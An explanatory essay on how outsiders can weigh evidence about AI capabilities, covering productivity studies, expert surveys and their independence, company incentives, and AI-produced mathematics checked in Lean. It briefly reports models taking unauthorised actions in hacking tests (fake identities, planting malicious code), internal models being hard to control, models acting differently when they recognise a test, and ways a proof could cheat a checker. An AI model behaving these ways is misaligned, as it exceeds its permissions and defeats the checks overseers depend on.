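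Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux (2024) found in *Human Learning about AI* that when an AI fails at a task humans find easy, or succeeds at one they find hard, people treat the result as strong evidence about its general ability. This is a sound way to judge a person, since someone who can't add is unlikely to know calculus, but it works badly for systems whose strengths are distributed differently. In a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice, users lost trust after unhelpful answers that were unlike anything a person would say, although other unhelpful answers were equally weak evidence about the chatbot.

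A tester can reduce the problem by testing the model on the actual work she has in mind instead of a puzzle she thinks is similar. Even then, a model that recognises the test may behave differently outside it.

### Whether people can tell that AI makes them faster

METR, which tests AI systems, has also studied people using them on their own work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had each worked on a large open-source project for about five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

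| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' own forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the programmers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time to about 80. Economists and machine learning experts who had read a detailed description of the study gave even less accurate estimates, so deferring to them would have increased the error.

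The sample was small, and METR later gave a range of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. The programmers also knew their projects very well, so AI had less to offer them than it might have offered a newcomer. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or to later models. But the programmers could choose not to use AI even when the coin toss allowed it.

It is odd that the programmers mistook a slowdown for a speedup, because the measured times came from their own reports after each task. One likely reason is that they did each task only once, so a programmer who spent two hours on a bug with AI never saw how long the same bug would have taken without it. Kahneman and Klein's condition of prompt, clear feedback is not met here, even for someone who has been programming for a decade.

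The slowdown was probably out of date by the time most people heard about it. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, estimated that AI now cut the returning programmers' time by 18% and the new ones' by 4%. The ranges for both estimates included zero (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%), but the researchers thought the real gains were probably larger.

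They thought so because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The study therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers gave up less money by refusing.

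Their reluctance is evidence that the tools had improved, but weak evidence of how much, because the programmers in the first study had also believed that AI was helping them.

Newer studies still give reasons to doubt people's estimates of their own speed. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had affected their work. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much the value of that work had increased were 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value when, for example, someone uses AI to build an elaborate chart in an hour that would once have taken a week but would not have been worth a week's work. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

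METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made them more realistic or too cautious, and the survey can't distinguish the two.

People inside an AI company can be just as generous in judging its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes informal polls in which Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR, which had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, called the polls very weak evidence. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a company doesn't speed up as much as its fastest employee. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most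 of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take METR's figure largely on trust.

The same gap appears outside METR's work. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) summarises a study that tracked 703 code repositories over two years in the IT department of NAV, a Norwegian public agency. Developers felt more productive with AI tools, but the amount of code they changed and how often they changed it did not rise significantly. They may still have been right, if they were writing better code rather than more of it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, finds the largest gains in reports from users and vendors and the smallest effects in independent measurements, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes.

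Measured gains can be large too. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which nobody had to work without AI. The researchers gave all participants the same task, speeding up a model-training program, and randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

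A user's report that AI fixed a particular bug is usually good evidence, because she can run the program and check. Her report that AI has doubled her speed is much weaker evidence, because it relies on a comparison with how long the work would have taken without AI, which she didn't observe.

### Too much trust and too little

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what a person typed, then either turned the sentence into a question or gave a stock reply. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so she could talk to it alone. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding or ability because its words resemble a person's.

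Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) compared ELIZA with modern systems in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. They chose ELIZA 23% of the time, GPT-4o 21% of the time, and GPT-4.5, when instructed to play a particular kind of young person, 73% of the time. Seeming human is not the same as being capable, but the similar rates for ELIZA and GPT-4o are a reason for caution about short chats, since GPT-4o could write working software and ELIZA could only reply.

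Modern systems produce a subtler form of the effect. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to exam questions and its explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants overestimated how often the model was right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Readers who can't judge an explanation seem to rely on its length or polish instead, as Goldman feared they would with a practised debater.

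The opposite mistake is to write a system off after one bad answer. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) let people watch a statistical model make forecasts before they chose whether to bet on its forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with language models. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would change their minds about whether a second question would be answered correctly after seeing a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one.

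Reacting more strongly to failure than to success can be rational. Suppose a user thinks a system is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time). A right answer should raise her confidence that it is good from 50% to about 61%. A wrong answer should lower it to about 11%, because good systems rarely fail.

This calculation is sound only if the system has one level of ability for everything she might ask. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word may still be excellent at summarising contracts, and she learns little about that from her failed test. One failure also doesn't show that the system can't do the task she tried, for the reasons given earlier about prompts and repeated attempts. People who give up on a system after one bad answer often don't return to it, so their opinion may describe a model the company retired long ago.

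### One name for different products

Two people who disagree about "ChatGPT" may have used very different products. Eadicicco explains that in early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offered some of their agents only to paying customers, while people on free plans mostly used chatbots, with tighter limits. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that only 3% of AI users paid. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, compared the free version to an eager but inexperienced intern and the paid version to a seasoned one.

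James Landay of Stanford saw little gap between free and paid AI, because companies keep moving advanced features into their free plans. Anthropic had just released Sonnet 4.6, which it said came close to the performance of the stronger models reserved for subscribers. Landay's point probably holds best for single answers. A user whose plan doesn't include agents can't find out how an agent would handle an afternoon's work, however good the chatbot's replies are.

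Many people do not use even the free chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026 and 24% did so daily, while 60% read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. At least 11% of adults therefore read AI summaries without using a chatbot, and may base their opinion of AI on those summaries. Some people may not notice when they are using AI, since the experts in the 2024 survey thought the public encountered it far more often than the public reported.

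Experience and opinion can also reinforce each other. The technology newsletter Platformer points out that daily users are more likely to pay for the best models, while others use whatever comes with their email account. Someone who gets a few good answers early on may subscribe, learn which prompts help and see better results, while someone who gets a few bad ones may keep the free version or stop. After a year, both can truthfully describe what they have seen, but each has little reason to believe the other's account.

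This complicates the advice to judge AI by using it. A test on a free plan is good evidence about that plan but much weaker evidence about what AI companies can build. To learn about that, a reader has to pay for a stronger system or rely on someone who has used one.

### Whether dislike leads to denial

Some people who worry about the dangers of AI also worry that the public will refuse to believe what it can do. They argue that most people dislike AI, and that people are reluctant to admit that something they dislike works well. If so, evidence of new abilities might only harden opinion, and warnings about powerful AI would sound like advertising for it.

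The evidence is mostly anecdotal. Campaigners report that strangers often tell them AI will never be very powerful. Online commenters call language models glorified autocomplete, or dismiss genuine videos of humanoid robots as computer-generated. But some humanoid robot videos are computer-generated, and people who post angry comments are not a random sample.

National surveys give little support to the idea that growing dislike of AI generally makes people deny what it can do. If it did, one would expect fewer people to think AI could replace workers. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. But the share who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Among adults under 30, whose concern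 was still rising, that share went from 61% to 73% over the same two years.

The surveys don't rule the idea out either. People can believe that employers will replace staff with AI that does the job badly, so their answers about jobs don't reliably show how capable they think AI is. National averages may also hide a smaller group who both dislike AI and deny that it works.

Even within that group, dislike may not be the cause. Someone may dislike AI because the only version she has tried kept giving her wrong answers. People can also resent a tool and still admit that it works. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of studies of AI coding assistants, found that most measures of developers' output and speed tended to be positive, while developers' assessments of the tools were often negative.

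To test properly whether dislike of AI distorts judgement, researchers would ask people how they feel about AI, have them predict how well a named system will do on particular tasks, and then run the system on those tasks. If dislike does distort judgement, the people who like AI least should underestimate the system most, even among those who have used the same version equally often. The test would also show whether enthusiasts overestimate AI, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

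## What agreement among AI researchers is worth to an outsider

Someone who distrusts her own impressions of a chatbot may prefer to go by what the most decorated researchers think. But Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, disagree about what those networks can do, so she can't use their best-known credential to decide which of them to believe.

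Hinton holds that language models understand language in the same way people do. LeCun told AFP in early 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models, according to Fortune (2025). He was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and has since left to start a company with a different approach, developing systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary of many experts' views. It notes that leading models now outscore PhD-level experts on a graduate-level science test and, if trends continue, could do research-level work in specialised scientific fields within a few years. It also warns that abilities can appear suddenly, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are.

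These positions conflict less than they seem to. LeCun made a forecast about one method, and high scores on a science test don't contradict it. Hinton made a claim about what goes on inside existing models. They do disagree about that, since LeCun thought text alone could not teach a machine even some very simple physical facts. Their track records don't settle the matter, because both men have been badly wrong about something and impressively right about something else, so the obvious next step is to ask the rest of the field.

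### What researchers have told surveys

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. A panel of researchers ran it while preparing a report on the future of their field between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses. About two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. The survey's best-known result is that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence.

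Fewer than 475 people may have answered that question, because respondents chose which topics to answer on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions about reasoning, and only 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the questions about general intelligence drew similar shares, the 76% is a share of about 170 to 260 people.

Fortune presented the figure as support for LeCun. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the question as being about large language models, although it covered all current AI approaches. This error doesn't weaken LeCun's case, since anyone who doubts all current approaches also doubts language models. But some respondents may have doubted LeCun's own approach too.

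The forum author who put the chance of general intelligence within seven years at well below 0.1% also relied on this survey. It offers little support for a figure that low, because a researcher who thinks something has a 15% chance of happening can honestly call it unlikely. The survey question was also only about scaling and gave no date. It did not cover what AI systems could already do, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model can draft a contract.

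Other surveys seem to suggest the opposite. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in the summer of 2024. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 to forecast when machines would overtake people, and the answers depended heavily on the question's wording.

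| Question | Survey | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will scaling up current AI approaches produce general intelligence? | AAAI | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| Is general intelligence inevitable? | O’Donovan and colleagues | 51% agreed, 24% disagreed, 25% neither |
| When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | Grace and colleagues | Even chance by 2047 |
| When will machines be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people? | Grace and colleagues | Even chance by 2116 |

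The first two results are compatible. A researcher who expects general intelligence to arrive eventually, through ideas nobody has had yet, belongs to both majorities. The last two are much harder to reconcile, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, lists this sensitivity to wording among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, but gives more weight to another weakness, that no expert can have a track record of predicting general intelligence.

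It is also hard to know whom the respondents represent. O'Donovan and colleagues randomly chose 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, but their analysis includes only about 4% of them. They assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply. The researchers also left "artificial general intelligence" undefined, so two respondents who agreed that it was inevitable may have been expecting different things.

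### Why ten experts can be worth one

Suppose that a survey had asked a clear question and nearly everyone had given the same answer. Goldman shows that even then the number of experts who agree may mean very little. His argument uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A researcher who would endorse a claim 80% of the time if it were true, and 40% of the time if it were false, has a ratio of 2. For an expert X and a claim H, the ratio is:

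P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)

When a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the reader should multiply this by another ratio, which takes into account that X has already spoken:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)

If Y repeats whatever X says, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Goldman compares this to a guru with slavish followers, whose number adds no support to the guru's opinion. The ratio is also 1 if Y adopts only 40% of X's opinions but does so just as often when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

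Agreement among researchers can be much stronger evidence when they reached their views independently. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 10 that some claim about AI is true, a probability of about 9%. Ten researchers then endorse it, and each is twice as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. If they reached their views independently, she should multiply her odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which gives odds of 1,024 to 10 and a probability of about 99%. But if nine of them would have echoed the first whether or not the claim was true, she should multiply her odds by 2 just once, which gives odds of 2 to 10 and a probability of about 17%.

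Most real cases lie in between. If each of the nine was 1.2 times as likely to agree with the first when the claim was true as when it was false, the probability that the claim is true comes to about 51%. An outsider couldn't tell from an open letter with ten signatures which of the three cases applied.

The same arithmetic applies to the AAAI survey. Suppose that only 171 people answered the question about scaling, that each answer had a ratio of just 1.1, and that everyone outside the 76% counted equally strongly on the other side. If all had judged independently, their answers would still multiply the odds that scaling will fall short by about 4,800. That would nearly settle the question, yet hardly anyone treats it as settled. People seem to accept that the answers aren't independent, because AI researchers read the same papers, use the same few models and listen to the same prominent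 colleagues.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could assume experts are independent until she has evidence that they are not. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are so often influenced by the same third parties. He still thought a second opinion counts if the second expert might have noticed that the first was wrong, either by running a separate experiment or by checking the first expert's reasons for flaws. So a researcher adds evidence by rerunning a colleague's test of a model, but adds almost none by sharing a link to it.

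A minority of researchers can outweigh a majority when the majority's opinions aren't independent. Suppose one researcher endorses a claim, six others endorse it because the first did, and three more investigate it separately and reject it. If each independent opinion changes the odds by a factor of 2, the seven together double the odds and the three divide them by eight. A reader who began at 50% should end at 20%. Goldman gives the example that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

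### Two camps

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how opinions cluster in AI. It is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI would come to do AI research by itself. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to this through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Interviewees also tended to report that their colleagues thought much as they did.

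Each camp had an explanation for the other's views. One company researcher said that people inside the labs had twice watched two years' worth of objections turn out to be false. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises about AI. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject of runaway self-improvement at a university risked looking like a crackpot, and a professor said that academics who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Some interviewees added that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, which would make opinion in both places more uniform even if nobody changed their mind.

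The sample is small, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The division is also imperfect, since one of the professors saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. Still, the interviews suggest that a reader should count fifty like-minded employees of one company, or fifty like-minded academics, as far fewer than fifty independent opinions.

An outsider can give more weight to what optimists and sceptics agree on. Fifteen of the interviewees, including some from each camp, distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected AI to find the ideas harder. Company researchers and academics have different experience and different reasons to go wrong, so they are less likely to have simply copied this view from one another. They could still all be wrong, as nearly everyone was about how soon AI would do advanced mathematics.

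### Who gains from being believed

Experts can also agree because they have the same interests. A novice can often look up who pays an expert, but Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole field is much harder to notice. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may all get used to exaggerating the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders.

Guerrero argues in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* that most philosophers have paid too little attention to what he calls strategic expertise contexts, and usually start instead with cases like a stranger giving directions, where the speaker has no reason to mislead anyone. In a strategic expertise context, both sides know that the expert understands the subject and the listener doesn't, and their interests differ enough to give the listener some reason for doubt. Patients are often in this position with doctors, and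 voters with politicians.

Guerrero argues that in such contexts a listener needs some evidence of an expert's competence and honesty before she is entitled to believe what the expert says. Even if this expert is honest and correct, she could easily have met one who wasn't, and she would have been unable to tell the difference. If she ends up with a true belief, she has been lucky, and he doubts that this counts as knowledge.

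Claims about AI capabilities fit his description. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public in autumn 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were not too dangerous. Forecasts of human-level AI also help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars companies are spending on computers.

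Critics have interests too, though usually smaller ones. LeCun's company will look like a better investment if language models reach a limit. Gary Marcus has staked much of his public reputation on the faults of deep learning. Many members of AAAI have spent their careers on symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic instead of learning everything from data. Among those who answered the AAAI survey's questions on reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic techniques would make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. They may think so because they know the strengths of those techniques or because they want their own work to matter, and the survey results don't show which.

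The usual remedy is for experts to disclose their interests. Guerrero thinks disclosure is useful but achieves less than people hope. Almost every expert has something to disclose if prestige and influence count as well as money, and customers already know that a salesperson wants to sell. He sees more promise in agreement among experts whose incentives differ. He also suggests a public database of experts and their records, from which anyone could draw a hundred names at random and see how opinion divides. The experts drawn would still have to answer, and the response rate in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey was only 4%.

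### Statements against interest

Courts sometimes admit a second-hand statement they would otherwise exclude if it was clearly against the speaker's interest, on the theory that people seldom invent things that harm them. Likelihood ratios show why this is sensible. Suppose an executive would praise a good new model 95% of the time and a poor one 80% of the time. Her praise then has a ratio of about 1.2, so a listener can almost ignore it. If she would admit that progress was disappointing 30% of the time when it was and 2% of the time when it wasn't, her admission has a ratio of 15.

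The surveys contain a few admissions of this kind. In AAAI's survey, 75% of those who answered the questions on evaluation agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research, and only 8% disagreed. Most of them spent more than a tenth of their working time on the practice they were criticising. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, researchers at companies, whose employers profit from hype, were more likely than those at universities to name it as their greatest worry about AI, though both figures were low (7% against 4%).

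It is often hard to tell which statements are against a company's interest. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Investors would have preferred to hear about a bigger jump, which is a reason to believe the modest description, but regulators may have found it reassuring.

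Warnings are ambiguous in the same way. When an AI company says that powerful models are dangerous, it invites regulation, but it also tells customers that its own models are powerful. Sometimes the regulation would hurt its competitors more. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of models that anyone can download. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say such scrutiny could entrench the largest companies. However, the chapter on ethics and safety in AAAI's report questions whether companies benefit from telling people that their technology will end humanity.

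Costly actions are better evidence of sincerity than words. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out dangerous hacking abilities. Delaying a release loses a company sales, so OpenAI was probably worried. In the same month, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its stated safeguards. Anthropic may have been right, but a company would be tempted to say this even if it were wrong.

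Individuals can also make sacrifices to speak out. Axios' *AI+* (2026) described AI company staff going public with their fears that February, some of them resigning in protest. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. People who give up a well-paid job over a belief almost certainly hold it, but they may still be wrong. Guerrero treats an expert's sincerity and the reliability of what she says as separate questions, and a resignation is mainly evidence of sincerity. Hinton's departure strongly suggests that he is worried, but it does very little to show that language models understand what they write.

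### Models that outsiders cannot use

In all these cases, a reader could in principle try a model herself instead of relying on experts, but she can't do this with the most advanced models. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. It also reported that both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and that these had been hard to control in internal tests. People outside the companies couldn't check these claims by prompting the models themselves.

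Such claims will probably become more common. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. The most common reason was that releasing a model would help competitors. Many also thought companies might earn more by using scarce computing power to speed up their own research than to serve customers. But others expected investors to demand products, and some thought secrets would leak anyway.

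The tests described above still apply to the November report. Employees of one company see the same internal results and talk to one another, so "many employees" may amount to one or two observations that spread through an office. Similar reports from two rival companies are stronger evidence, although staff move between them and read the same news. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe it has far stronger models in reserve, but much less if they believe it can't control or sell those models. Readers therefore have more reason to trust the employees about these problems than about the models' power, though the two are related, since a weak model would not be so hard to contain.

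Outsiders can check some of these claims later, as with Goldman's eclipse. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would soon release Astra widely, which would let customers compare the model with the company's description of it. But it also said that only trusted testers would get Astra's most powerful hacking abilities at first, so the public would still be unable to test the claim that had caused the delay. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so ordinary users may never be able to check its description of that model.

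### What outside evaluators can add

Evaluators with special access can fill part of the gap. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models while testing them on hacking tasks. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

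Unlike a company's own employees, an evaluator of this kind forms its opinion by a separate route and doesn't profit from sales. In the earlier example, nine echoing colleagues left the reader's probability at 17%. If an outside evaluator then ran its own tests and reached the same conclusion, with a likelihood ratio of 5, her probability would rise to 50%. Evaluators can also run the same test on several companies' models, which no single company is well placed to do.

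Outside evaluators can't give the reader direct assessment, because she still has to take their word for what they found. They also aren't fully independent of the companies. A company can decide which unreleased models to share and for how long. Its choice of model matters because a finding about one version may not hold for the next. It may also limit what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

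Outside testing can also do more to support a warning about an unreleased model than a reassurance about one. The institute's 19 cases prove that models can take unauthorised actions during hacking tests, but an evaluator who fails to get a dangerous result in three weeks has not proved that the model can't produce one.

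## Mathematics in 2025 and 2026: results that anyone can check

Outsiders who can't use an unreleased model can sometimes still check its output. The clearest examples come from mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. In October 2025, OpenAI staff wrongly announced that a model had solved some minor open problems. Thirteen months later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and strangers confirmed the proof within a day.

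### Solutions that already existed

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began listing them on a website in 2023. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted in October 2025 that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" on the site. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems.

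Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. Weil's post later disappeared. Anyone who had seen the references could have corrected Weil without following the mathematics, but his readers saw only the number of problems.

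It is harder to tell whether a result is new when a model writes its own proof. That December Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price gave batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. It made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problems as easier than they were. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own before any human. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977.

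Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) also describes a larger search led by Google DeepMind. Researchers ran the company's Gemini model on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site marked as open and reported solutions to 13. Nine of the solutions were old ones that people had forgotten.

Barreto and Price had a new solution by 4 January 2026. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This time OpenAI published the proof with comments from nine leading mathematicians. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it without hesitation to the Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's top journals.

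In early 2026, Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, described a smaller success in a note called *Claude's Cycles*. The problem concerned a network of m³ points with three arrows leading out of each. Knuth had spent several weeks looking for a general way to divide the arrows into three round trips, each visiting every point exactly once. His friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, which found a rule for odd values of m on its 31st attempt. Knuth then proved that the rule works for every odd m, and wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI.

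Anyone who can write a short program can test Claude's rule for m = 5 by following the three trips and checking that each visits all 125 points. Such tests can't show that the rule works for every odd number, which requires a proof and someone able to follow it, in this case Knuth.

### How a proof checker works

Even specialists can struggle to follow a long proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of stacking spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that after four years of review, twelve referees said they were 99% sure the proof was correct. Hales started a project to check the proof by computer and finished it in 2014.

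The principle behind such checks is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements. Each statement must either be an axiom, meaning a basic assumption fixed in advance, or follow from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "A implies B". For example:

1. 7 is odd.
2. If 7 is odd, then 7 × 7 is odd.
3. 7 × 7 is odd.

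Line 3 obeys the rule because line 1 matches the first half of line 2, and line 3 matches the second half. A clerk who had never heard of odd numbers could confirm this. In a complete proof, earlier lines would justify lines 1 and 2 in the same way, back to the axioms. The clerk doesn't need to know who wrote the list or whether the author is honest.

Lean uses a different system of logic from Hilbert's, but it also checks each step of a proof against fixed rules. A large part of Lean translates the shortcuts that people and AI models use into elementary steps, and a much smaller part, the kernel, checks those steps. If the large part makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result, so a user mainly has to trust the kernel.

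An author could still try to cheat, and an AI system trained to get its proofs accepted might find a way to do so. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, deals with this in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He poses four questions about any such proof:

- Is the formal statement the right one?
- Does the code compile, meaning that Lean accepts it without errors?
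- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a fault in Lean?

Software can do most of the work on the last three. Rute (2025) described a simple trick on a Lean forum, which is to put contradictory assumptions before the theorem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel will accept a proof of whatever comes next. A tool called comparator guards against this by confirming that the code proves a statement kept in a separate file, according to Reservoir, an index of Lean packages. According to Lean's reference manual, building hostile code can compromise a computer and make any later check on that computer meaningless. Careful checkers therefore build the code in isolation, or export the proof as plain data and check that.

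Lean has had a bug that could have let a false proof through. To reduce this risk, programmers have written proof-checking kernels in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Agreement between kernels is therefore better evidence that a proof is correct than agreement between ten researchers who have all read the same papers.

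Someone who understands both the theorem and Lean still has to check that the theorem has been translated correctly. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that this is much less work than checking a proof. It gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is short to state but takes hundreds of pages to prove.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant. If each family roughly matches one problem, the model succeeded on about one in eleven. Outsiders couldn't repeat the attempt, because OpenAI had released neither the model nor its prompts. Business Standard's *OpenAI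 shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers. About 45% of the 722 came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did.

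Lean code didn't always cover a paper's main result, though. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, quoted Buzzard's finding that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. Buzzard called the corollary impressive and noted that OpenAI had never said the code covered the main theorem. A reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code would still have believed that a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

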